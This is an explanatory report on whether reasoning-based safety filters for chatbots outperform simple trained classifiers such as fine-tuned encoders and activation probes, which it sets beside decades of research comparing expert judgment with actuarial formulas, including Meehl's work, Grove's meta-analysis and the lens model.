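# When Reasoning Models Lose to Simple Trained Classifiers in Safety Filtering

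## What are the two ways of screening text for harm?

A safety filter labels a piece of text as harmful or acceptable. Companies that run chatbots often use one filter to check what users ask and another to check what the model answers. Social platforms run similar filters on posts. Chatbot developers also train the model itself to refuse harmful requests, but Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) note in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that current refusal training does not withstand attacks well enough, so a separate filter is still useful.

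Developers build these filters in two main ways. They can train a classifier on labelled examples, so that it returns a score after one pass over the text, or they can have a language model write out its reasoning about the text before it gives a verdict. People often call the trained classifier "simple", meaning that it is trained on labels and takes little compute to run. Some of these classifiers are also small. For example, in *To Jev or Not?*, a comparison of hate-speech filters, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026) fitted a logistic regression to weighted counts of words and characters. But many are neural networks with hundreds of millions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and a few have billions.

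The question "What common household chemicals can be combined to make a dangerous gas?" can serve as an example throughout. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), its statement of how Claude models should behave, Anthropic imagines 1,000 different users sending this message. Most are probably curious or worried about an accident, and a few may intend harm. Anthropic concludes that Claude can probably say which products to keep apart, since the information is useful and easy to find. It wants Claude to hesitate more over a request for detailed step-by-step instructions for making such gases at home. A filter has to allow or block the first question with no information about which of the 1,000 users sent it.

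### Filters that score in one pass

A fine-tuned encoder is a language model that developers have adapted to output labels instead of text. Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, built one called LeanGuard on ModernBERT-large, an open encoder with 395 million parameters. LeanGuard splits the chemicals question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network relates every token to every other and condenses the result into one list of numbers representing the whole text. Three small output layers turn that list into three verdicts: whether the request is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the chatbot complied or refused. Before the chatbot answers, only the request verdict matters, which comes with a probability, such as 0.62.

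Na trained LeanGuard on 127,465 conversations with verdict labels. It never receives a written policy. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), developers of traditional classifiers collect thousands of examples that follow a policy, and the classifier has to infer the policy from what the harmful examples have in common. So the 0.62 mostly reflects how annotators labelled similar questions. If they marked nearly everything about toxic gas as harmful, LeanGuard blocks the worried parent too, and an operator who wants to change that has to relabel the data and retrain the classifier.

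An activation probe is far smaller, because it borrows the work of the model that it monitors. While a chatbot processes the chemicals question, it computes a long list of numbers for each token at each of its layers. These are its activations, also called hidden states. The plainest probe takes the activations x₁ to xₙ of the n tokens at one middle layer, multiplies each by a single learned list of weights w, averages the results and adds a constant b:

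score = σ( (w·x₁ + … + w·xₙ)/n + b )

Here σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. To train the probe, developers run labelled messages through the chatbot, store the activations and fit w and b to the labels. The chatbot has to compute its activations anyway, so the only extra computation is the probe's own arithmetic. Kramár and colleagues estimate that a language model doing the same job would need more than 10,000 times as much computation as their probes. They trained theirs to catch requests for help with cyberattacks, so a probe for dangerous gases would need its own labelled examples. Averaging dilutes a single harmful line in a very long prompt, so for long inputs Kramár and colleagues designed probes that keep the highest-scoring token instead.

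Decision models are the newest kind. They take criteria in plain language, as a chatbot would, but return only probabilities over fixed answers. The category got its name when the company TypeSafe released Jev in September 2026. *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM* (Willison, 2026) describes three kinds of question a user can ask it: a yes/no question, a choice among options, and a rating along described levels. An operator could send the chemicals message with the question "Is the sender seeking help to hurt someone?" and a note that questions about which products to keep apart do not count. The model would return a probability of "yes", perhaps 0.2.

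How Jev computes that number is not public. Almeida (2026), in *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, the founder's own account, says that it produces all its answers in parallel instead of token by token, and that the company trained it for calibration, meaning that a higher stated confidence should go with higher accuracy. The open counterparts that Paschalides and colleagues tested are easier to describe. One of them, Laya, puts scoring layers on ModernBERT-large, the same encoder that underlies LeanGuard. Another, SemIf, takes an unmodified language model and reads off the probability of each permitted answer. In every case the operator writes criteria and supplies no labels. Willison's complaint is that a bare number gives no hint of which words in the message produced it. (He adds that a chatbot's explanation of its own decision may not be accurate either.)

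### Filters that write before they rule

A reasoning guard is a language model fine-tuned to write a chain of reasoning and then a safety verdict. The best-known example is GuardReasoner, which Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) released in versions with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Given the chemicals question, such a guard might write that the sender names no victim, that product warning labels carry the same facts, and that the sender asks what is dangerous but not how to produce it, and then give the verdict "unharmful". Each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next, so the verdict can in principle depend on the whole chain.

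Liu, Gao and colleagues trained the model in two stages. They first fine-tuned it on 127,000 labeled samples containing 460,000 written reasoning steps. They then used preference training on hard samples to push the model towards reasoning that ends in the correct verdict. Training a reasoning guard therefore requires labels as much as training an encoder does, and it also requires reasoning text. Na trained LeanGuard on the same corpus with the reasoning removed.

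A prompted reasoning model works from written rules instead. OpenAI released one such model, gpt-oss-safeguard, in October 2025 in sizes of 20 and 120 billion parameters. It takes a written policy and the content to judge, and returns its reasoning and a conclusion. For the chemicals question, the policy might allow warnings about products that react badly and forbid production instructions. If the operator later decides that the policy allows too much or too little, they can change it by editing a sentence.

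Such a model has still learned from labels. OpenAI developed the approach in an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, which it trained by rewarding the model for matching human experts' judgments on policy-labelling tasks. But the operator can skip collecting labels for a *new* policy. A general chatbot can fill the same role without special training. Kramár and colleagues attached each message to a fixed detection prompt, sent it to a Gemini model and extracted the verdict from the reply.

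### Screening prompts and screening responses

All five kinds of filter can screen the user's prompt, the chatbot's response, or both, though a given filter may be trained for only one. A filter screening a prompt has to guess at a purpose that the text may not reveal, as with the chemicals question. Much of that uncertainty goes away when it screens a response, because an answer that names two products and advises opening a window is visibly different from one that lists quantities and equipment, whoever asked for it.

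The timing differs as well. A filter on prompts runs once, before the chatbot starts, so the user waits for it once. A filter on responses has to work while the answer appears on the screen, unless the operator withholds the answer until the check is done, because otherwise the user could read the harmful part before the filter catches it. Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, a companion paper on filters for text and images, therefore reran a one-pass classifier after every sentence and stopped the answer as soon as the score crossed a threshold. This method cut off 95.0% of harmful answers before they finished, typically 7% of the way in. At the same setting, it also interrupted 28.5% of benign answers, which is far too many for an ordinary product.

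### Counting the errors

Every filter that returns a score has that trade-off. The operator picks a threshold, and the filter flags any text that scores above it. The chemicals question, with a score of 0.62, gets flagged at a threshold of 0.5 and passes at 0.9. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful text but also raises more false alarms.

Suppose a filter screens 10,000 messages, of which 100 are harmful. The base rate, meaning the share of messages that are harmful, is then 1%.

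| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |

Recall is the share of harmful messages that the filter flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless messages that it flags, here 99 out of 9,900, or 1%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 80 out of 179, or about 45%. More than half of the flags are wrong despite the low false-positive rate, because harmless messages are so common. Accuracy obscures this problem, since the filter labels 98.8% of messages correctly. A filter that never flagged anything would score 99%.

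F1 combines precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean, which stays low if either of them is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the table, F1 is about 57%, but F1 depends on the base rate. If half the test set were harmful and the filter's recall and false-positive rate stayed the same, its precision would rise to almost 99% and its F1 to 88%. Some studies report macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for the harmful and harmless classes. Macro-F1 for the table is 78%, since the filter does very well on the harmless class.

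F1 measures performance at one threshold, while AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes it across all thresholds. The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves, and the area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect ranking gives 1 and random guessing gives 0.5. But most of the curve lies at false-positive rates that no operator would accept, so a filter can have a good AUROC and still perform poorly at acceptable rates. Some studies therefore report recall at 1% false positives, which is the share of harmful items the filter catches when its threshold is set to flag at most 1% of harmless ones.

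The operator needs a score to adjust, and a model that writes only "harmful" or "unharmful" doesn't provide one. Researchers can recover a score by reading the probability the model assigned to the word "harmful" when it gave its verdict. Na did this to compare a reasoning guard with LeanGuard.

### One pass against a written chain

The most obvious difference between the two approaches is speed. An encoder processes all the tokens of a message in one pass through the network. A language model that generates text needs a separate pass for each token it produces, and it must finish one token before starting the next. More hardware helps to serve many users at once, but the tokens in a single chain of reasoning must still be generated one at a time.

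Na estimates that a reasoning guard whose chain has T tokens uses roughly (T + 1) × (size of the guard / size of the encoder) times as much compute as the encoder. With a chain of 100 tokens, a guard of 1.24 billion parameters and an encoder of 395 million, the ratio is 101 × 3.1, or a little over 300. The formula overstates the gap somewhat because it counts every step as a full pass, while in practice a language model stores and reuses its earlier computations. Na summarizes the gap as about a hundredfold.

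Guards that write out their reasoning take much longer than those that don't, though the gap varies between studies. In his study of text-and-image filters, Na timed a reasoning guard that wrote about 238 tokens per verdict at 10.1 seconds, about 150 times as long as the 68 milliseconds a one-pass classifier took on the same graphics card. *REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller gap for text. Llama Guard 3, a filter from Meta with 8 billion parameters, writes about three tokens and took 29 milliseconds. The GuardReasoner of the same size wrote about 269 tokens of reasoning and took 792 milliseconds, or 27 times as long. The length of the reasoning mattered more than the size of the model in this comparison, since even the GuardReasoner with 1 billion parameters, an eighth the size of Llama Guard, took 425 milliseconds, nearly 15 times as long as Llama Guard.

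Decision models use a single pass, which keeps their cost low. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared Jev, a decision model, with several fast commercial language models that graded the same texts against the same written criteria. The language models cost 16 to 325 times as much as Jev and took 28 to 350 times as long.

These multiples apply to every message the filter screens. OpenAI reports that safety reasoning took up to 16% of total computing power in some of its launches. A company might accept that if the reasoning caught harm that a classifier misses.

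### Why the answer is disputed

This report is about when a reasoning model is better at screening text for harm than a simple classifier trained on labels, and when it is worse.

The chemicals question seems to call for reasoning, since a sensible person would stop and think about who might be asking. Liu, Gao and colleagues report that their largest reasoning guard beat Llama Guard 3 by 20.84% in F1 on average. Na objects that such comparisons change the architecture, training data and training objective along with the reasoning, so nobody can tell which of them produced the gain. His own test removed only the reasoning chain and found no loss of accuracy. He also doubts that a chain should help with moderation, because moderation is a short decision with a few possible answers, while written reasoning has shown large gains mainly in mathematics and symbolic problems. A chain can set out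 the innocent and malicious readings of the chemicals question, but it is based on the same twelve words that the encoder sees.

OpenAI, which gives away its reasoning models for this task, takes a position in between. It recommends reasoning from a policy when harms are new or changing, the domain is too nuanced for small classifiers, labelled examples are scarce, or a delay is tolerable. It concedes that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better. Psychologists have studied a similar dispute for about seventy years, comparing experts who think a case through with formulas fitted to past cases.

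## What did decades of comparing experts with formulas find?

In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess worked with the Illinois parole board to predict which prisoners would break parole. He listed 21 facts about each man, such as the type of offence, the length of the sentence, his age, his father's nationality and whether he had ever held a job. He gave each man one point for every fact that experts considered favourable. Recht (2025) reports in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* that one of the 68 men with at least 16 points committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

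Prison psychiatrists had also sorted parolees into likely successes, likely failures and doubtful cases. The psychologist Paul Meehl later compared their record with that of Burgess's tally. Pollock reproduces Meehl's figures in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. Recht gives the same figures for the psychiatrists but different ones for the tally.

| | Correct when predicting success | Correct when predicting failure |
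|---|---|---|
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
| Burgess's tally, in Meehl's account | 76% | 69% |
| Burgess's tally, in Recht's account | 86% | 51% |

The two accounts of the tally probably use different cut-offs (Recht's treats ten or more points as a prediction of success). In Meehl's version, the tally was somewhat worse than the psychiatrists at predicting success and much better at predicting failure. In Recht's, it did about as well as the better psychiatrist on each. The right-hand column measures precision, and the share of actual violators each forecaster caught can't be calculated from it. The psychiatrists had the easier job because they could label a man doubtful, while the tally had to make a prediction for every man.

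Later sources disagree about the size of the study. Meehl's book reports 1,000 parolees and two psychiatrists. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, correct the number of parolees to 3,000, with 1,000 men from each of three prisons, and mention three psychiatrists.

### Meehl's question

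In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Meehl asked which of two ways of combining facts about a person gives more accurate predictions: clinical judgment or a mechanical rule. In clinical judgment, a specialist weighs the facts informally. A mechanical rule is specified so completely that a clerk could carry it out, and it is called actuarial if it is based on how often things happened in past cases.

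Meehl compared clinicians with rules only when both worked from the same data and the prediction was a choice among a few possible outcomes, such as whether a parolee reoffends. He thought clinicians were indispensable for open-ended questions. The data could include anything recorded in a form the rule could use, even a clinician's impressions from an interview. Meehl also accepted that a clinician might notice a rare, decisive fact that the rule leaves out, such as a broken leg in someone the rule predicts will go to the cinema. He still wanted to score both on their average success over many cases, a choice that Recht thinks largely decides the result in advance.

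Meehl found 16 to 20 relevant studies, depending on how strictly they are counted. In all but one, the formula's predictions were about as accurate as the clinician's or more accurate. Grove and Meehl later withdrew that exception because its statistics were inflated and it should have counted as a tie.

In one of the better studies, by Sarbin, counsellors at the University of Minnesota showed no visible advantage over an equation in predicting the first-term grades of 162 freshmen, although they had much more information. A clerk entered each student's high school rank and aptitude test score into the equation. The counsellors had both numbers, as well as an interviewer's notes, interest and personality tests, an eight-page form that covered such things as hobbies and the books at home, and their own interview with the student. For the women, the counsellors' predictions had a correlation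 of 0.69 with the actual grades, and the equation's had one of 0.70 (a perfect prediction would give 1). For the men, the correlations were 0.35 for the counsellors and 0.45 for the equation. Meehl judged in 1954 that the two methods did not differ significantly, but in 1996 he and Grove called the gap for the men significant.

Wittman's study of electroshock therapy for schizophrenia found a much larger gap. She rated each patient on 30 items and added up the ratings, using weights she chose by judgment from earlier research. Her scale correctly predicted the outcome for roughly 81% of the 343 patients, compared with 45% for the psychiatric staff. The staff also judged how the treatment had turned out, which probably made their own predictions look more accurate. Some of the items were subjective, such as whether the patient had an "anal-erotic" or "oral-erotic" character. The formula therefore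 relied on clinicians for its inputs but combined them better than clinicians did.

Another study in the book separates those two jobs more clearly. Skilled judges read interviews with clients and rated a set of specific factors, and a crude formula combined the ratings. On new cases, the formula's output correlated at 0.52 with the clients' later progress. When the same judges predicted that progress directly from the same interviews, their predictions had no validity, and the judges did not agree with one another.

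Meehl also considered whether the best experts could beat the formula even if the average expert could not, but only five of his studies scored the clinicians individually. In one, 14 counsellors predicted the grades of 543 students. Eleven were less accurate than a two-variable equation, and the other three were more accurate by margins that could easily have been due to luck. At Harvard in 1936, three members of the freshman dean's office made predictions for 100 students, and an equation was more accurate than two of them. Meehl pointed out that someone always comes first in such a group, and that only a study over time could show whether the winner was skilled or lucky.

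He was more cautious about the evidence as a whole than his reputation suggests, and wanted more research before anyone generalized. Nearly all of the studies predicted success in training, return to crime, or recovery from psychosis. The clinicians' skill was often unknown, and one study identified its clinician only as a Bavarian physician. Some researchers had tested their equation on the same people they had fitted it to, which makes any equation look more accurate than it is. Others had chosen the weights by hand, which put their equation at a disadvantage.

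In 1989 Dawes, Faust and Meehl reviewed the research in a *Science* article, "Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment". The actuarial method had equalled or beaten the clinical one in virtually every one of nearly 100 comparisons in the social sciences. For a fair test, they required both sides to use the same data and researchers to check the formula on new cases, which addressed one of Meehl's main worries from 1954.

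### The count of 136 studies

Grove and four colleagues published the most thorough count in 2000, in a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies. They searched work published in English since the 1920s for predictions of human behaviour or health, and found 136 studies. These covered psychiatric and medical diagnosis, job performance, parole violation and the bankruptcy of firms. A mechanical rule could be a regression equation, an unweighted tally, a computer program or a cut-off on a single measurement, as long as anyone applying it would get the same answer.

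How far the count can be trusted depends on the rules Grove and his colleagues used for admitting studies. Both methods had to make predictions about the same people, since otherwise one might have had easier cases. They excluded comparisons in which clinicians could decline to predict but the formula could not, which is the weakness in Burgess's data. Where a "maybe" clearly meant medium confidence, they kept it and scored it as an intermediate value. They also excluded studies in which each side had information that the other lacked. Clinicians were allowed to have more information than the formula, and in most of the included studies they did, but the formula never had more than the clinician. Finally, they excluded studies that reported no significant difference without giving the accuracy of each method, which may have removed some ties.

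The 136 studies contained 617 separate comparisons. Some researchers had tested many formulas against many judges, and counting each pair would have let a few large studies dominate. Grove and his colleagues therefore took the median difference in each study as its single result. To put different measures on one scale, they transformed the figures first. A hit rate p, the share of predictions that are correct, becomes the arcsine of its square root. If a clinician is right 50% of the time and a rule 60%, the effect is

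arcsin √0.60 − arcsin √0.50 = 0.886 − 0.785 ≈ 0.1

They treated 0.1 as the smallest difference worth noticing. By that standard, the mechanical rule was more accurate in 63 studies (46%), the two were about equally accurate in 65 (48%), and the clinician was more accurate in 8 (6%). Grove and Meehl's preliminary count in 1996 was 64, 64 and 8.

That threshold is nine or ten percentage points of accuracy when the clinician is right 50% to 60% of the time, about seven points when the clinician is right 80% of the time, and five points only when the clinician is right about 90% of the time. So the middle group of 65 contains some differences, in either direction, that a hospital or a parole board would probably care about. Some later summaries get the threshold wrong. Recht, for example, puts it at about five points.

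The most common result, by a narrow margin, was a tie, so it is more accurate to say that formulas seldom lose to experts than to say, as people often do, that formulas beat them. Grove and Meehl think a tie should count for the formula because it is usually cheaper to use. That is a reasonable argument about cost, but it is not evidence of greater accuracy. Their stronger point is that the clinicians usually had extra information, so a tie often means that this information did them little good.

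The eight exceptions had no obvious feature in common. They did not cluster in medicine or any other field, which disappointed Grove, who had hoped to find areas where clinicians do better. He and Meehl attribute the exceptions to sampling error and the clinicians' additional information, though they acknowledge that a reader who favours human judgment could see a few areas of real expertise instead. But if the two methods were equally good, chance should have produced about as many results clearly favouring clinicians as formulas, and instead 63 favoured formulas and 8 favoured clinicians.

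Clinicians' experience and years of training made little or no difference to how they fared against the formula. The advantage of mechanical rules also held across types of judge and types of task. The choice of formula mattered somewhat more, with weighted linear equations doing best and plain unweighted sums less well. The most surprising result was that clinicians did relatively worse when the data included an interview, where one would expect a perceptive human to have the advantage.

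### Later reviews

In 2006 Ægisdóttir and colleagues covered 56 years of research on predictions by mental health practitioners and found 67 studies. In their most rigorous sample, of 48 effects, statistical methods were 13% more accurate than practitioners. Recht reports that 52% of the comparisons favoured the statistical method, 38% were about equal and 10% favoured the clinician, which is close to Grove's result. The advantage depended on the type of prediction, the formula and how much information each side had. For violent or criminal behaviour it was 17%, according to a summary by Palo Alto University.

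These reviews drew on many of the same old studies. In 2021 Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues examined systematic reviews of how well people and structured tools predict offending. They found that two thirds of the primary studies dated from the 1980s or earlier, and 89% had serious flaws. Many of the studies used an official decision, such as a legal or administrative ruling, instead of asking anyone for a judgment. Such decisions are a poor substitute because an official may detain someone for reasons unrelated to a forecast.

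The group then collected only studies that directly compared risk assessment tools with unstructured judgment. *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* (2025) pools 31 of these, with 45,673 risk judgments. The tools predicted violent, sexual and general offending significantly better, and the result held after the researchers allowed for the risk of bias. The older finding therefore holds for predictions of crime under a much stricter test.

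### Doctors against diagnostic rules

The findings look different in medicine, where doctors use short scoring rules to decide, for example, whether a swollen leg needs a scan for a blood clot or a twisted ankle needs an x-ray. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, 2015) gathered 31 studies in which a rule and a doctor assessed the same patients. Each rule had to come from statistical analysis of earlier patients and be tested on new ones. The review recorded how many people the rule and the doctor each cleared as healthy, and how many of those were in fact ill.

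They found 41 comparisons between a rule and a doctor's judgment alone. The two missed a similar proportion of diagnoses in 33 of them. The rule missed more in 6 and fewer in 2, but in those 2 it also raised more false alarms. Their counts can also be sorted by which one did better on either missed diagnoses or false alarms without doing worse on the other. The doctor did so in 14 comparisons and the rule in 7, which is very different from 63 against 8. The remaining comparisons were 16 ties and 4 trade-offs.

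Sanders and colleagues think that different thresholds explain most of the pattern. Designers who want a rule never to miss a blood clot will set it to flag almost anyone who might have one. A doctor's threshold is implicit and varies between doctors and even between cases. It also depends on the question, since a doctor needs more evidence to diagnose a fracture than to order an x-ray. Two forecasters who are equally good at telling the sick from the healthy can therefore make quite different errors, and so can two equally good safety filters if their operators choose different thresholds.

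The doctors may also have had more help than the clinicians in Meehl's studies. They often filled in a form that prompted them to collect diagnostic facts systematically, which can itself improve accuracy. They also had the patient in front of them, while the rule used only a handful of items.

This evidence is poor, and its biases could favour either the rules or the doctors. Sanders and colleagues judged 27 of the 31 studies to have a high or unclear risk of bias on at least two of four criteria. Researchers often applied the rule to old records, possibly already knowing the diagnosis, which would favour the rule. In some of the ankle studies, doctors probably knew that every patient would get an x-ray regardless, so they could say an ankle wasn't broken without risking a missed fracture. The Ottawa ankle rules looked wasteful by comparison in two of the three studies. But in a randomized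 trial that put the same rules into practice, 79% of patients assessed with the rules were sent for an x-ray, compared with 99.6% of those assessed by emergency doctors using their own judgment. Doctors who judge well on paper may not act on that judgment when a missed fracture would be their fault.

So the review gives good reason to doubt that formulas always beat experts, and weaker reason to think that doctors are better than formulas. It also covers a different kind of prediction from the ones parole boards make. A doctor examining an ankle judges whether it is already fractured, which an x-ray can check the same day, while a parole board has to forecast years of someone's behaviour and may never learn the outcome.

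### When people match a recidivism formula

Researchers have since tested that difference in feedback by experiment. In 2018 Dressel and Farid showed 400 people recruited online short descriptions of real defendants from Florida and asked whether each would commit another crime within two years. The participants were right 62% of the time, and COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use, was right 65%. The case for such tools looks weak if untrained people can nearly match COMPAS.

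Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, suspected that the design had helped the participants. Each description contained only five facts, all good predictors, and participants learned after every answer whether they had been right. The rearrest rate was 48%, so participants who assumed it was about half were close to the truth. Lin and colleagues varied all three conditions in a study of 645 participants, who made 32,250 predictions and earned more money for better ones.

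Under the original conditions they got almost the original result, with 64% accuracy for people, 65% for COMPAS and 68% for their own logistic regression. Then they asked about rearrest for violent crime, which happened to only 11% of the same defendants. COMPAS and the regression were each right 89% of the time. People who received feedback reached 83% in their last ten answers, while those who did not reached only 60%. Most of the errors made without feedback must have been false alarms, because missing every violent offender would lower accuracy by only 11 points. The participants had repeatedly been shown the true base rate, but this helped them much less than seeing outcomes one after another.

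Anyone could have matched the formulas' 89% accuracy by predicting that nobody would be rearrested. Lin and colleagues therefore also measured how well people and the formulas ranked offenders by risk, using only participants who received no feedback. They added two groups of offenders with scores on ten more risk factors, such as employment, friends and drug use. When the description gave little beyond age, sex and past arrests, people ranked offenders about as well as the formulas did.

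With the longer descriptions, participants fell behind both an established risk questionnaire and the regression. In the group where 9% returned to prison, the half that participants rated riskiest contained 58% of those who returned, compared with 50% expected from a random half. The half rated riskiest by the questionnaire contained 74%, and the regression's half contained 80%. In the other group, where 29% were rearrested, the figures were 57% for participants, 62% for the questionnaire and 66% for the regression.

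Scientific American reported that some of the researchers behind the 2018 study contested these results. The participants were also laypeople, so the experiment cannot establish how a judge or a probation officer would do. Their task was probably easier in one respect, because every added fact was relevant and clearly worded, while a real case file also contains distractions. With the longer descriptions, the participants ranked offenders about as well as they had with the short ones, while the regression improved with the same additional facts.

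## Why does a formula often beat an expert with the same facts?

The lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik proposed in the 1950s, helps identify where people lose accuracy when they predict an outcome from a set of facts. A judge cannot see the outcome, only cues to it, such as a parolee's age or a student's test score. The outcome and the judge's prediction are each related to these cues, and the judge is accurate to the extent that the two relationships match.

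### The lens model equation

To apply the model, a researcher needs a set of cases with the cues, the judge's predictions and the actual outcomes. The researcher fits one weighted sum of the cues to the outcomes, which gives an ordinary statistical formula, and another to the judge's predictions, which gives a formula that copies the judge. The judge's accuracy, r, is the correlation between the predictions and the outcomes. It depends on four other correlations:

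r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1 − Re²)·√(1 − Rs²)

- Re measures how predictable the outcome is from the cues. It is the correlation between the outcomes and the statistical formula's output.
- Rs measures how consistent the judge is. It is the correlation between the judge's predictions and the output of the formula that copies the judge.
- G measures how well the judge's weights match the right ones. It is the correlation between the outputs of the two formulas.
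- C measures how much valid knowledge the judge has beyond the cue model. Each formula leaves errors, and C is the correlation between the two sets of errors. It is positive if the judge tends to go above their usual weights in the cases where the outcome also turns out higher than the cues suggest.

The equation follows from splitting the outcome and the prediction into two parts each. If every quantity has a variance of 1, the outcome is Re times the statistical formula's output plus √(1 − Re²) times a leftover, and the prediction is Rs times the copy's output plus √(1 − Rs²) times a different leftover. Multiplying the outcome by the prediction gives four products. A regression's leftover is uncorrelated with every cue, so the two products that pair a formula with a leftover average zero. The averages of the other two products are the equation's two terms.

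Suppose a counsellor predicts students' grades with G = 0.9, Re = 0.7, Rs = 0.8 and C = 0.

| | Calculation | Correlation with actual grades |
|---|---|---|
| Counsellor | 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 | 0.504 |
| Formula that copies the counsellor | 0.9 × 0.7 | 0.63 |
| Formula fitted to actual grades | 0.7 | 0.70 |

This counsellor's weights are nearly right, and most of the lost accuracy comes from applying them inconsistently. A low test score may count heavily on Monday and hardly at all on Thursday. The copy uses the same weights every time, so its Rs is 1. Building it requires only a record of the counsellor's predictions, not of how the students turned out.

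The counsellor could make up the difference with knowledge beyond the cues, but would need a lot of it. Since √(1 − 0.7²) × √(1 − 0.8²) is about 0.43, raising C by 0.1 adds only 0.043 to the counsellor's accuracy. The counsellor matches the copy when C is about 0.29, and the fitted formula when C is about 0.46.

The equation has two limitations. A low Rs can mean that a judge is erratic, but it can also mean that the judge consistently follows a rule that isn't a weighted sum, such as worrying about one score only when another is low. If that rule is valid, it raises C. Correlation also ignores any error that is the same in every case. Overestimating everyone's risk by the same amount doesn't lower r, so the equation can't account for the many false alarms from Lin and colleagues' participants when they got no feedback.

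### Formulas that copy the judge

*Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) tested such copies on a diagnosis that should have favoured clinicians. Meehl had collected 11 personality-test scores for each of 861 psychiatric patients clearly diagnosed with psychosis or neurosis, and had asked 29 clinical psychologists to rate every patient's profile of scores from least to most psychotic. Clinicians believed the pattern among the scores mattered more than the individual scores, and a weighted sum ignores patterns.

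The typical psychologist's ratings correlated 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the typical copy's output correlated 0.31. The copy was more accurate than the psychologist in 25 of the 29 pairs, and no psychologist was much more accurate than their copy. The gain was small partly because the scores were weak cues, with an Re of 0.46. G was 0.68, Rs was 0.77 and C was only 0.08. When Goldberg fitted each copy to a tenth of the profiles and tested it on the rest, the copy was still more accurate than the psychologist in 72% of the comparisons.

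The patients came from seven hospitals and clinics, and in one sample of 181 the result clearly reversed, with the psychologists scoring 0.20 and the copies 0.13. In that sample, G was only 0.24 and C was 0.19. The psychologists' usual weights barely worked for these patients, so applying them consistently helped little, and whatever else the psychologists noticed helped more.

Averaging all 29 psychologists' ratings of each patient helped more than copying did. The average correlated 0.35 with the diagnoses. A copy of the average did slightly worse, at 0.33, presumably because averaging had already removed most of the noise. But the average requires 29 psychologists, and a simple rule that adds three of the scores and subtracts two others reached 0.44, compared with 0.39 for the best single psychologist.

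*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) pooled five decades of lens model research. The working paper covers 259 tasks from 78 papers, with nearly 320,000 individual judgments, and the version published in 2008 covers 249 tasks from 86 papers. On average, the judges' predictions had a correlation of 0.55 with the outcome, while linear models fitted to their judgments had a correlation of 0.64. The mean values were 0.81 for G (how well the judges' weights matched the best weights), 0.79 for Re (how predictable the outcome was), 0.80 for Rs (how consistently the judges applied their weights) and 0.05 for C (how much valid knowledge the linear models missed). Imperfect weights and inconsistency therefore reduced the judges' accuracy about equally.

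The figure for the copies is probably too high, because it is calculated as if a copy works as well on new cases as on the ones used to fit it. In addition, about four fifths of the tasks were laboratory tasks, in which experimenters often calculate the outcome from the cues, so judges have little chance to know anything beyond them. The copies' advantage was 0.10 in the laboratory and 0.06 in the field.

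The copies' advantage was only 0.01 in the 27 tasks with expert judges, compared with 0.11 in tasks with novices. The experts weighted the cues less accurately than the novices did, but their C was 0.17, compared with 0.03 for the novices. Copying an expert therefore lost nearly as much accuracy by discarding valid knowledge as it gained by removing noise. Some of that knowledge may have come from information that the researchers never recorded as a cue.

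A later review, *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016), found less of a difference. It covers 35 studies and leaves out any in which judges got feedback or a chance to learn. ("Bootstrapping" is the field's name for replacing a judge with a copy.) The copies were again more accurate on average, with no clear evidence that their advantage depended on expertise. Results varied a good deal between studies. In one, clinicians who estimated IQ from inkblot tests beat their copies by 0.14 to 0.17, but five students beat theirs by 0.19, so expertise can't be the explanation. That study had only 30 patients for fitting ten weights, which is too few to make a good copy. It remains uncertain how much experts know beyond the cues, but neither review found that they beat their own copies on average.

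### Equal and random weights

If copies succeed by removing noise, it may hardly matter which weights they use. Dawes and Corrigan tested this by building 10,000 formulas with random weights for each of five tasks. They fixed only the direction of each cue in advance, so that a higher test score, for example, always counted in a student's favour. They also tried weighting every cue equally, after putting all the cues on the same scale. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) reports the resulting correlations with the outcome.

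| Task | Judges | Copies of judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Students' grades, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
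| Values of ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – |

Random weights did about as well as the judges' own weights, and equal weights beat the copies in all five tasks. So the copies' success doesn't show that the judges' weights were good. The judges knew whether each cue should raise or lower the prediction, which was enough for the copies to do well. In the ellipse task, the experimenters computed each ellipse's value by multiplying its size, shape and shade in pairs and adding the products. Even after people practised with feedback, a plain sum of the three cues came closer to the true values than their estimates did.

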